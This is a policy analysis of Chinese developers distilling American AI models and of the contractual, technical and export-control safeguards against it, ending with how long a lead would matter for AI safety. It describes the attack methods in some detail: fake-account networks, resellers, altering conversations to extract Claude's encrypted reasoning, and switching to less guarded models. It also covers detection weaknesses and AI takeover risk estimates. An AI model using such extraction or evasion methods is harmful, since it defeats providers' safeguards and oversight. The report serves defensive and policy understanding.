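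The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These errors don't disprove the main accusation. Anthropic's description of the fake accounts is detailed and partly independent of the advisory, and the two agree on most of the companies involved. But the errors are a reason to give little weight to the agencies' unsupported judgement about timelines.

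The Chinese government called the accusations baseless, according to DW, and the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer questions from Fox News in February, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In correspondence with the referees of their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied training the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they accepted that the web pages used in pretraining would have included some text written by AI.

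### How many months it saves

Anthropic is in the best position to measure the effect, but it hasn't published a figure. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. In September it said its own research had found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It didn't give the size of the uplift or describe the student model. Results from a large student model trained once with Claude's answers and once without them would resolve much of the disagreement.

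Others who think distillation is decisive rely mostly on evidence that it is common. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models. The papers are good evidence of what Chinese researchers do, but they can't show how much later the models would have arrived without distillation. The companies' persistence is slightly better evidence that distillation matters. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Its engineers evidently thought the newest Claude was worth having, but since access took only some fake accounts, even a small benefit could have justified the effort.

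Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training and doesn't expect its effect on the lag to be easy to measure. He thinks the effect is shrinking because developers use distillation mainly to give a model its first examples of how to reason, and a growing share of final performance comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models, makes the same argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) and adds that China has plenty of experts who could write such examples by hand. Chinese companies prefer to distil because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

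Epoch AI takes a position between these views, weakly favouring a compute saving of several-fold but less than tenfold. For the R1 students, the saving was several-fold on science questions and far larger on maths, but each figure comes from a single benchmark. Olmo 3, whose developers used some distillation, matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because other improvements contributed. If methods improve 3x a year, the formula given earlier implies that a threefold saving shortens the lag by about five months and a fivefold saving by about seven.

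These figures overstate what American models contribute, because they compare distillation with no distillation at all. A Chinese company that lost access to Claude and GPT could still distil its own largest model, as American companies do, or someone else's open one. The American models' contribution depends on how much better they are as teachers than these substitutes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a "temporary setback", worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for giants such as Alibaba that have plenty of data. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people who spoke to aiproem credited China's quick catch-up mostly to DeepSeek, whose open base models save other Chinese companies from pretraining their own.

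If access to American outputs saves a follower between a third and a half of the compute it would otherwise need, the formula implies that it shortens catch-up by two to three months, or by one to two if methods improve 10x a year. The estimate of one to three months is based on these figures. The assumed saving is a judgement, and the effect could be much larger in a new field where only the American models are good. An effect of a year or more is very unlikely, because it would require at least a fifteenfold saving, well beyond what even Epoch AI's broader comparison supports.

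Distillation may also shorten the measured lag by more than the real one. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), the White House said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but look comparable on selected benchmarks. Epoch AI has a similar worry. This effect would help explain why Chinese models trail by more on private tests than on public ones. Lebovic replies that distilled models are no longer always worse than the originals, citing the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. That is a fair objection to the White House's blanket claim, but a model can have one strong skill and still be weaker overall.

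## Rules and safeguards against distillation

If access to American models' answers saves Chinese developers one to three months, ending that access completely would lengthen their lag by about as much. No measure so far has come close to ending it. American companies have long forbidden distillation in their contracts, and in 2026 they tightened their technical safeguards considerably. The US government has mostly issued warnings.

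### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use their services to develop competing AI models. Anthropic's business terms go further and rule out any "competing product or service". Taken literally, this could cover a start-up that uses Claude to write legal software, because Anthropic now offers a legal plug-in. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of these three companies and of xAI and DeepSeek as of November 2025, and found that some were much stricter than others.

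Anthropic's terms bind only those who accept them. A reseller does so when it opens a Claude account, but a developer that rents access from the reseller, or a company that buys transcripts of other people's conversations, may have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic can close an account that breaks its terms, and it can sue the account holder if it can identify them. Even if it won, it would have trouble collecting damages from a company whose money is in China. Anthropic's February 2026 list of responses to distillation included better detection and stricter account checks but no lawsuit.

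No court is publicly known to have enforced a terms-of-service ban against a company for training on a rival's outputs. PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in court* describes an analysis, published through Princeton University, that found no clear legal basis for these bans. The researchers warned policymakers not to rely on them. They also thought AI companies should be scrutinized for training on public data while forbidding others to train on their outputs.

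Copyright is an even weaker basis for a lawsuit. US copyright law protects only works by human authors, so an answer that Claude wrote by itself probably has no copyright. If an answer has an owner, it is usually the customer. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Generative tooling terms reviewed* (2026), businesses that use Claude through Google's cloud own all its outputs, and Anthropic assigns them any rights it has. This leaves Anthropic with little to sue over. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, because the follower studies how a model behaves without taking its code or weights. The comparison assumes the follower had lawful access, which is doubtful if it used fake accounts.

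Trade-secret law may be more promising. Reverse engineering a product is normally legal, but Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* explains that a developer who has accepted terms forbidding it may be guilty of misappropriation. The company whose model was distilled would still have to show that something secret was taken. That would be hard for ordinary answers, which it sells to millions of people, and easier for reasoning that it hides.

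Terms of service that ban distillation have done little on their own to stop Chinese developers. The ban was already in place when Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in February 2026, and its next count was about 190 million. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the Chinese companies were clearly not obeying the terms, so any effect on Chinese catch-up has to come from enforcement. The terms still give Anthropic grounds to close accounts, and they may restrain American companies, which a rival can sue in US courts.

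### Identity checks and unusual traffic

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries, so it must check who its customers are. In February it tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. Students, independent researchers and new companies therefore face stricter checks before they can use the service. Anthropic has not published how many fake accounts these checks stopped. Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against a large reseller. One network Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

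Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts, because a request to analyse data can look innocent on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands like it. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI suggested other warning signs, such as accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. Some legitimate customers also behave this way, especially companies that run automated agents overnight.

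Anthropic's figures show that the number of requests per account is a poor guide to distillation. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), Z.AI used 273 accounts to make over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days. That is about 730 per account per day, which a programmer with a busy coding agent could also reach. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 customer requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. A per-account limit low enough to stop Moonshot would also stop most paying customers.

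### Hidden reasoning

American companies' most specific defence is to hide their models' reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls attempts to extract this reasoning one of the most urgent forms of distillation.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a recent attempt to stop distillation. During a long task, Anthropic sends the customer's software an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, which the software returns with its next request so that Claude has the full context. Some distillers altered the surrounding conversation to make Claude reveal the record's contents. Anthropic's service now returns an error if anyone has changed the conversation.

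The check covers every account on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models. On four slightly older models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation-related abuse in new accounts. Several Claude models also can't read a reasoning record unless the request comes from the account that created it or a linked one. This makes it harder for banned distillers to continue old conversations from a new account.

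This protection also burdens honest developers. Many programs replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, or change the available tools halfway through, and both can now cause errors. A developer can choose to drop the reasoning instead, but Claude may then write significantly more text, which costs money. Anthropic has built substitutes for the most common edits. It has not published any measurement of how much distillation the protection prevented.

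In the *DistillGuard* experiment described earlier, training on answers without the reasoning more than halved the student's maths score. This drop greatly exaggerates the strength of the defence, because a competent developer would notice it and discard the data. Hiding the reasoning therefore prevents only the improvement the follower would have made with the full answers. In this experiment, the student's score didn't rise even with the full answers, so there was no improvement to prevent.

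The same study tested rewording the teacher's answers and corrupting some of them. Neither change did much harm to the student's maths or coding. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether altered answers would protect a teacher that is far ahead of its student.

### Weakened answers

The three agencies still recommend that companies alter their answers to suspected distillers by varying the responses, limiting the depth of the reasoning, writing in an inconsistent style or quietly switching to a weaker model. They also mention differential privacy, here meaning the addition of controlled random noise to a model's outputs. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate for every customer who receives them.

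Secrecy makes these measures more effective, because a distiller who knows that it is getting bad data will stop using it or open another account. It also makes them less fair, because an honest customer who doesn't know about the bad data can't complain or switch to another service. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that the agencies are advising companies to quietly degrade the service for people against whom they have proved nothing. The agencies did recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

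Anthropic had already faced this problem in June, when it released Fable 5 and announced that it would secretly make the model less helpful to people who seemed to be developing competing frontier models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. Anthropic's separate safeguard against distillation was visible to users from the start.

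By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to route flagged requests visibly to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Willison quotes the company as saying it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could aim them narrowly and release them quickly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards take longer to build well because users can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Three months later, the agencies recommended much the same secrecy towards suspected distillers.

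Visible safeguards also annoy honest users. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a user describes asking Fable to help find bugs in a 200,000-line program. A safeguard blocked the first request, and an Opus model answered without understanding the task. On the second attempt, Fable did the work. The block may have come from the safeguard against hacking rather than the one against distillation, but a false alarm from either wastes the same amount of an honest user's time.

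### Sharing warnings between companies

When one company blocks a distiller, the distiller may move to a competitor. The agencies say distillers' systems automatically switch to another route when one fails. Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, companies that had seen the same actors on their own services helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies want allied governments to take part too.

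Nobody has published a measurement of how much this sharing reduces distillation. It should help most against large resellers, whose traffic reaches several companies. But honest customers could lose access to several services at once because of one company's mistake, and their usage data could be shared more widely than they expected.

### Sanctions threats and talks with China

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, wrote the White House memorandum that promised to help companies against distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memorandum came a month before Trump's planned trip to Beijing. The government became more threatening in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly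 using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable to create the model. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports, citing unnamed sources, that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu the same month. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That offer may achieve little, because even in the United States it is unclear which kinds of distillation count as theft. In public, China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, and the government threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to hold back Chinese AI, according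 to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies encouraged distillation as a way to make small, cheap models for industry. Chinese government documents don't tell companies to use American models for this. American pressure may have had some effect on developers. One person told Reuters that several had asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

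Tom's Hardware mentions efforts in Congress to sanction companies for malicious distillation, but none had become law by September. CTB with Zhou Zhou noted in mid-October that the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation either.

Putting a company on the Entity List would restrict its supply of American technology but wouldn't close its fake accounts. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the list in January 2025, for other reasons, and the agencies accuse the company of collecting billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. Financial sanctions would probably be a stronger deterrent because they could scare off foreign customers, banks and investors, but they could also harm American businesses that rely on Chinese open-weight models.

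### What the safeguards can't reach

American companies cannot control some of the model outputs that other developers train on. Developers can buy logs of conversations that honest customers had with Claude or GPT, and detection will not help because the original traffic was not suspicious. Many of the models' other answers are already on the public web.

Owners of open-weight models can't prevent distillation by closing accounts, because anyone can run the models privately. American developers train on the outputs of open-weight models too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

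Blocking most of the traffic also doesn't necessarily remove most of the benefit, because distillers can do useful work with a small part of what they now collect. If safeguards had stopped 99% of the 190 million exchanges, 1.9 million would still have got through. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples in two languages, though such a small set would help today's stronger models less.

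A follower can also switch to a less guarded model. The lead among American companies has typically changed hands after about seven weeks, so a developer that loses access to the best model can often find one nearly as good elsewhere. Sometimes an older model from the same company is good enough. According to unwire.hk, Z.AI first targeted Fable's hacking abilities and moved to Opus 4.6 after Anthropic strengthened Fable's protection. Opus 4.6 was about four months older. This is the clearest reported case of a safeguard changing a distiller's behaviour, although the account comes from Anthropic. The stronger protection probably delayed Z.AI by much less than four months, since even being unable to distil any American model would delay a Chinese developer by only one to three months.

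Safeguards have therefore probably added less than a month to the Chinese lag so far. Anthropic began introducing its strictest check on hidden reasoning only at the end of August 2026, after Chinese developers had collected the data for their summer models. The only delay publicly linked to safeguards is that of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, and that claim comes from one unnamed source in The Business Times. The effect may be larger in 2027. Chan told VOA he expects it to appear first in the smaller updates between flagship models, because these depend most on post-training.

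## Chip controls and distillation safeguards acting together

Chip controls and distillation safeguards could delay Chinese developers more together than separately, because a developer short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by training on answers bought from a stronger model. Both policies tightened in the autumn of 2026, and reports of delayed Chinese models soon followed. Those reports are the closest thing so far to a test of the combined effect, but a weak one.

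### Why a chip shortage makes answers more valuable

A chip shortage should raise the demand for distillation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a Chinese developer wants worked solutions to hard programming problems. It can run its own model on a problem hundreds of times until one attempt passes, which takes five chip-hours, or it can buy a solution from Claude for $1. At $2 per chip-hour, buying saves $9. If chip controls push the price in China up to $6 per chip-hour, buying saves $29, since the solution still costs $1 because Claude runs on American companies' chips.

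Blocking distillation should then do more harm to a developer that has already lost chips. Suppose the answers a developer buys save it as much work as all its own training chips can do. By the formula given earlier, with compute growing 5x a year and methods improving 3x, its lag would grow by these numbers of months:

| | Can buy answers | Can't buy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its chips | 0 | 3.1 |
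| Loses half its chips | 1.3 | 6.1 |

Losing half its chips delays the developer by 1.3 months if it can still buy answers, and by three months if it can't. The two measures together delay it by 6.1 months, although their separate effects add up to little more than four.

A developer still needs chips for pretraining and for the attempts its own model makes during reinforcement learning, so answers can't replace chips as fully as they do in the example.

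The Institute for Progress wants tighter limits on rented and smuggled chips. According to a second-hand account in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the institute calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. The formula gives a similar lead before distillation, about 12 months.

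But distillation may not explain the whole difference between 13 months and the actual lag of about 6.5 months. If methods improve 10x a year instead of 3x, a 16-fold disadvantage implies a lag of only 8.5 months, which leaves two months for distillation to explain. Chinese developers also save one another work by publishing their weights. The institute's estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit.

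### Distillation needs chips too

Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls also limit distillation. The think tank IAPS repeats the argument in *AI Distillation Attacks*, citing Anthropic. Anthropic supports export controls, and the argument helps it explain why good Chinese models don't prove that the controls have failed.

However, simply training on the collected text takes few chips. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in September contained 190 billion tokens of new text by a low estimate and 4.8 trillion by a high one. Training a model of DeepSeek V4-Pro's size on the lower amount would take about 5.6 × 10²² operations, or 0.6% of the computation used to pretrain V4-Pro. The higher amount would take about 15%. A developer with enough chips to build V4-Pro would therefore have enough for this training.

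Anthropic's argument is stronger for the stages before and after a developer trains on bought answers. The developer first needs a capable base model, and afterwards it needs chips for reinforcement learning. More chips at either stage make the bought answers more useful.

In Anthropic's figures, Alibaba accounted for about 151 million of the 190 million exchanges, although it has far more chips than Moonshot or Z.AI. Alibaba is also a much bigger company with many more engineers, so the comparison doesn't settle whether companies with fewer chips distil more. Still, companies that aren't desperate for chips clearly want answers from American models too.

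### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

On 17 November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times, which carried the review, reported that the records show distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Chinese companies have built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

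In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise the agents.

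Reuters concluded that distillation could undercut the chip controls. The documents make that plausible, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a lack of computing power was a reason to reuse American models' expensive answers. But documents about distillation can't show how much less Chinese companies would distil if they had more chips. American companies also distil, without a comparable shortage, and a factory in any country has good reason to want a small, cheap model.

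Most of the examples also involve small student models and fairly old teacher models, so they are better evidence about AI in Chinese industry than about how Moonshot or DeepSeek keeps up with the frontier. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, losing access to distillation will hurt a company that has relied on it for years more than one that has never used it.

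### From Claude to Astra to Gemini

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave an early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained from Claude by about 90 to 99%. Anthropic can only count distillers it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic also said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. A company is unlikely to give up revenue just for appearances, but the number of tokens blocked doesn't show how many months the safeguards delayed catch-up.

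Later that month, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also tightened its defences. By early December, several Chinese companies were trying to distil Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, which Google had opened to more users only in November. Google was closing suspicious accounts and preparing further safeguards, according to unwire.hk's *傳中國 AI 企業轉向蒸餾 Gemini 4 Google 據報停用可疑帳戶* (2026).

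The developers said their gains from Gemini had been limited so far, but they had used the models for less than a month, and nobody has checked the claim independently. If the gains stay limited, losing Claude and Astra matters more than the number of other American models suggests. If the gains improve, the safeguards at two companies will have done little more than lead distillers to switch to a third.

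### The late models

Most of the evidence of delays comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, which cited unnamed people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot. According to The Business Times, one of them blamed distillation safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 and thought the new rule on rented chips could lengthen the delay.

The rule can't have caused Z.AI to miss its original date in November. It had been in force for only a week, and Z.AI would have begun training such a large model long before that. The safeguards fit the timing better, because Anthropic had been tightening them since late August. But we can't tell from one person's account how much of the delay they caused.

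Large models also run late for ordinary reasons. GLM-5.5's size alone put it at risk of delay, and DeepSeek V4 was already late months before the rule on renting chips and the strictest safeguards were introduced.

Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Z.AI says it matches much larger models. If so, some of the capability expected from GLM-5.5 arrived on time in a smaller model; otherwise, GLM-5.4 was just a stopgap. Chinese start-ups have a reason to release something on schedule. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* points out that they are unprofitable and need new models to attract the funding they depend on. A shortage may therefore lead to weaker models rather than later ones.

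A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace K4 would come out around January 2027. A 12-month gap would delay it to around the middle of 2027.

By the formula, a six-month delay corresponds to losing about three-quarters of a company's computing power. A loss that large is possible for Moonshot. cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* says the company has relied mainly on servers in South-East Asia, and Reuters' source said chips available in China could not fill the gap.

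However, the forecast assumes the worst case, and some data centres may still get licences. Moonshot is also trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

Moonshot's actions are more convincing than its forecast. Boursorama's machine translation of the Reuters story, *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, mentions an earlier report that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment. If the report is right, the company lost capacity it had been willing to pay a lot for.

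Insiders have reasons to blame Washington. A start-up can explain an export rule to its investors more easily than a failed training run, and saying that American rules have hurt it may help it get chips or money from the Chinese government. But evidence that the rules hurt may also encourage Washington to keep them, so Chinese companies don't always gain by exaggerating.

Moonshot's public and private accounts also conflict. In July the company told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. In November one of Reuters' sources said that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company. Both statements could be true if distillation helps Moonshot's work but doesn't explain K3's main improvements. But American officials are threatening sanctions, which gives Moonshot an obvious reason to play down distillation in public.

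Tencent's president, Martin Lau, is a better source than the unnamed insiders. Hindustan Times reports that he told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would be late. He spoke on the record to people who assess the value of Tencent's shares, so he had less reason to invent bad news. He did not say how many months the delay would be.

### Post-training and pretraining

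Chan expects distillation safeguards to slow the updates between flagship models first. Chan told VOA that limits on rented chips would have a major effect on the huge pretraining runs behind the flagships. That effect should come later, because those runs take longer to plan and finish.

Z.AI's experience fits this prediction poorly. GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, came out in November, while the flagship GLM-5.5 was late, and the delay was partly blamed on safeguards. One case can't refute the general pattern, especially since flagships need post-training too, but the distinction is a weaker guide to release dates than it first seems.

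It may also be fading. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%. If Chinese developers shift their compute the same way, losing rented chips will slow their updates as well as their flagships. They will also have fewer chips for the reinforcement learning that could replace lost distillation.

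### How much the rented chips matter

The newest estimates put rented computing power at about a fifth of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that the rented share rises to a third if one counts only chips suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters. By the formula, losing a third of its computing power would set a developer back a little under two months.

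ChinaTalk's six-month figure refers to a lead in computing power, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress expects China's total computing power to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. If China lost a third of its computing power, it would need about seven and a half months to replace it at that rate. Its models would fall behind by less than that because better methods would keep improving them in the meantime.

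The rule could matter more over time. Before it took effect, the institute expected rented computing power to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Losing all of it would set Chinese models back by about one month at the 2026 level and by 1.7 months at the 2027 level.

A complete cut-off is unlikely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a middle path as more likely than either strict enforcement or a looser policy based on deals with Beijing, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all. According to Hindustan Times, possible workarounds include middlemen renting chips in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and Beijing letting in Nvidia H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong.

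### Predictions for 2027

The companies differ enough in their exposure to be worth comparing. Moonshot and Alibaba are the most exposed if Triolo is right about their reliance on foreign data centres. Z.AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems for Huawei's chips, and Constantin reports that Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of Nvidia chips to fall back on.

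If Washington enforces the rule strictly and American companies block most distillers, the following delays seem most likely. They are judgements based on each company's exposure and the size of the effects calculated above.

| Developer | Expected delay | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 3 to 6 months | Kimi K4 comes out between April and July 2027 |
| Z.AI | 2 to 4 months | GLM-5.5 comes out between January and March 2027 |
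| Alibaba | 1 to 2 months | Flagship models in the second half of 2027 |
| Tencent | 1 to 2 months | Hunyuan updates in the first half of 2027 |
| DeepSeek | Under 1 month from the rule on renting | Flagship models in the second half of 2027 |

If Kimi K4 appears in January or February and clearly beats K3, the rule has probably not hurt Moonshot much yet. If Moonshot is six months late and DeepSeek isn't, the rule is a likely cause. If both are late by the same amount, a shared cause, such as the safeguards or a general slowdown, is a better explanation. DeepSeek could also be late because Huawei's chips cause trouble in training, so its release dates alone won't be enough to identify the cause.

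The kinds of mistakes the models make may help separate the effects of the two policies. Anthropic says the distillers mainly wanted Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use, so effective safeguards should slow progress in those skills first, probably by the spring of 2027. A shortage of pretraining compute should hold back factual knowledge, as it did with DeepSeek's smaller models. But a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning would also hurt coding and tool use, so slower progress in those skills would not prove that safeguards worked.

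If Chinese labs lost all rented chips and all access to American models' answers, China's overall lag would probably grow by three to five months, or by two to three and a half if methods improve 10x a year. Most of that increase would appear by the end of 2027. The lag depends on the best Chinese model, so a delay at Moonshot matters less if Alibaba or DeepSeek has an equally good one. An increase of one to two months is more likely, because licences, workarounds and some distillation would still give Chinese labs partial access. That would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between benchmarks.

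## How long a lead would have to be to matter for safety

Chip controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by one to three months so far, and distillation safeguards by less than one month. Proposals for using a lead to make AI safer require leads of one month to more than ten years, and the expected safety gains are small in those that require only a few months. A few extra months could still help. How much they help depends mainly on how fast AI is improving at the time and on whether the leader actually slows down.

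### What a developer could do with extra months

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants companies to use extra time for testing, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to fix.

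A company could also wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. In November 2026 Amodei backed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians from very wide ranges. By these estimates, the one to three months of lead from chip controls would roughly offset the first delay to American companies, but probably not the second.

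Other people can use the time too. Suppose a new model can find security holes, and its developer gives it first to software companies so that they can repair their products. This helps only if they finish before attackers get an equally good model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats both waiting times as random, each with a constant rate. If the developer plans no public release, the chance that the defenders finish first is

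**A / (A + D)**

where A is the attackers' average wait and D the defenders'. The paper's baseline value for A is about 12.6 months. If repairs take six months on average (an invented figure), the defenders finish first 68% of the time. Delaying the attackers by another three months raises this to 72%. Making the repairs three months faster raises it to 81%, so governments that want to use a lead for defence may gain more by helping with repairs than by lengthening the lead.

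A lead also gives governments time to negotiate. AI systems might help with this by designing better ways to check what chips are doing or by searching for secret data centres. Those ideas come from *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a draft plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. (The "distillation" in its title just means a summary.)

### How much time the proposals ask for

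In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how hard the world is trying to reduce that risk, which largely determines how much time there is for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading company's lead of two to nine months and aims to hand the safety work over to AI systems quickly, perhaps clumsily. In Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with little support. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk.

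Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk that AI systems take over at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Plan A has far more money, cooperation and political support as well as more time, so these estimates don't show that ten years alone would cut the risk from 45% to 7%.

The American lead over China falls mostly within Plan C's range, and another one to three months would seldom extend it to the year that Plan B requires. But Plan C depends on the leading company's lead over every competitor, including American ones. The leading American company typically loses first place after about seven weeks, so it may not have even the two months at the low end of Plan C's range.

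The AI2040 roadmap recommends that a company with a lead of Plan C's length keep most of it until its AI systems can do both AI research and safety research. A month's pause at that point would produce far more safety work than a month's pause today, and researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Waiting also raises the chance that the company loses control of a system before the pause begins. The roadmap recommends keeping some of the lead for after the company hands over to AI systems, which will need time to proceed carefully. Even so, it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, because the company would have too little time and too few resources.

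The roadmap makes an exception when security is poor and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods. The leader then loses almost nothing by slowing down, because China slows down too. American companies could slow to the pace China would keep by itself. Something similar should hold for distillation, since a follower can't train on the answers of a model that nobody has built yet. So although copying shortens a lead, it also means the leader loses less by slowing down.

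*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed scenario about a short lead, put China about six months behind in mid-2026, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Both figures are close to current estimates, which supports the scenario's near-term forecasting but is little evidence for the much stranger events it describes for 2027.

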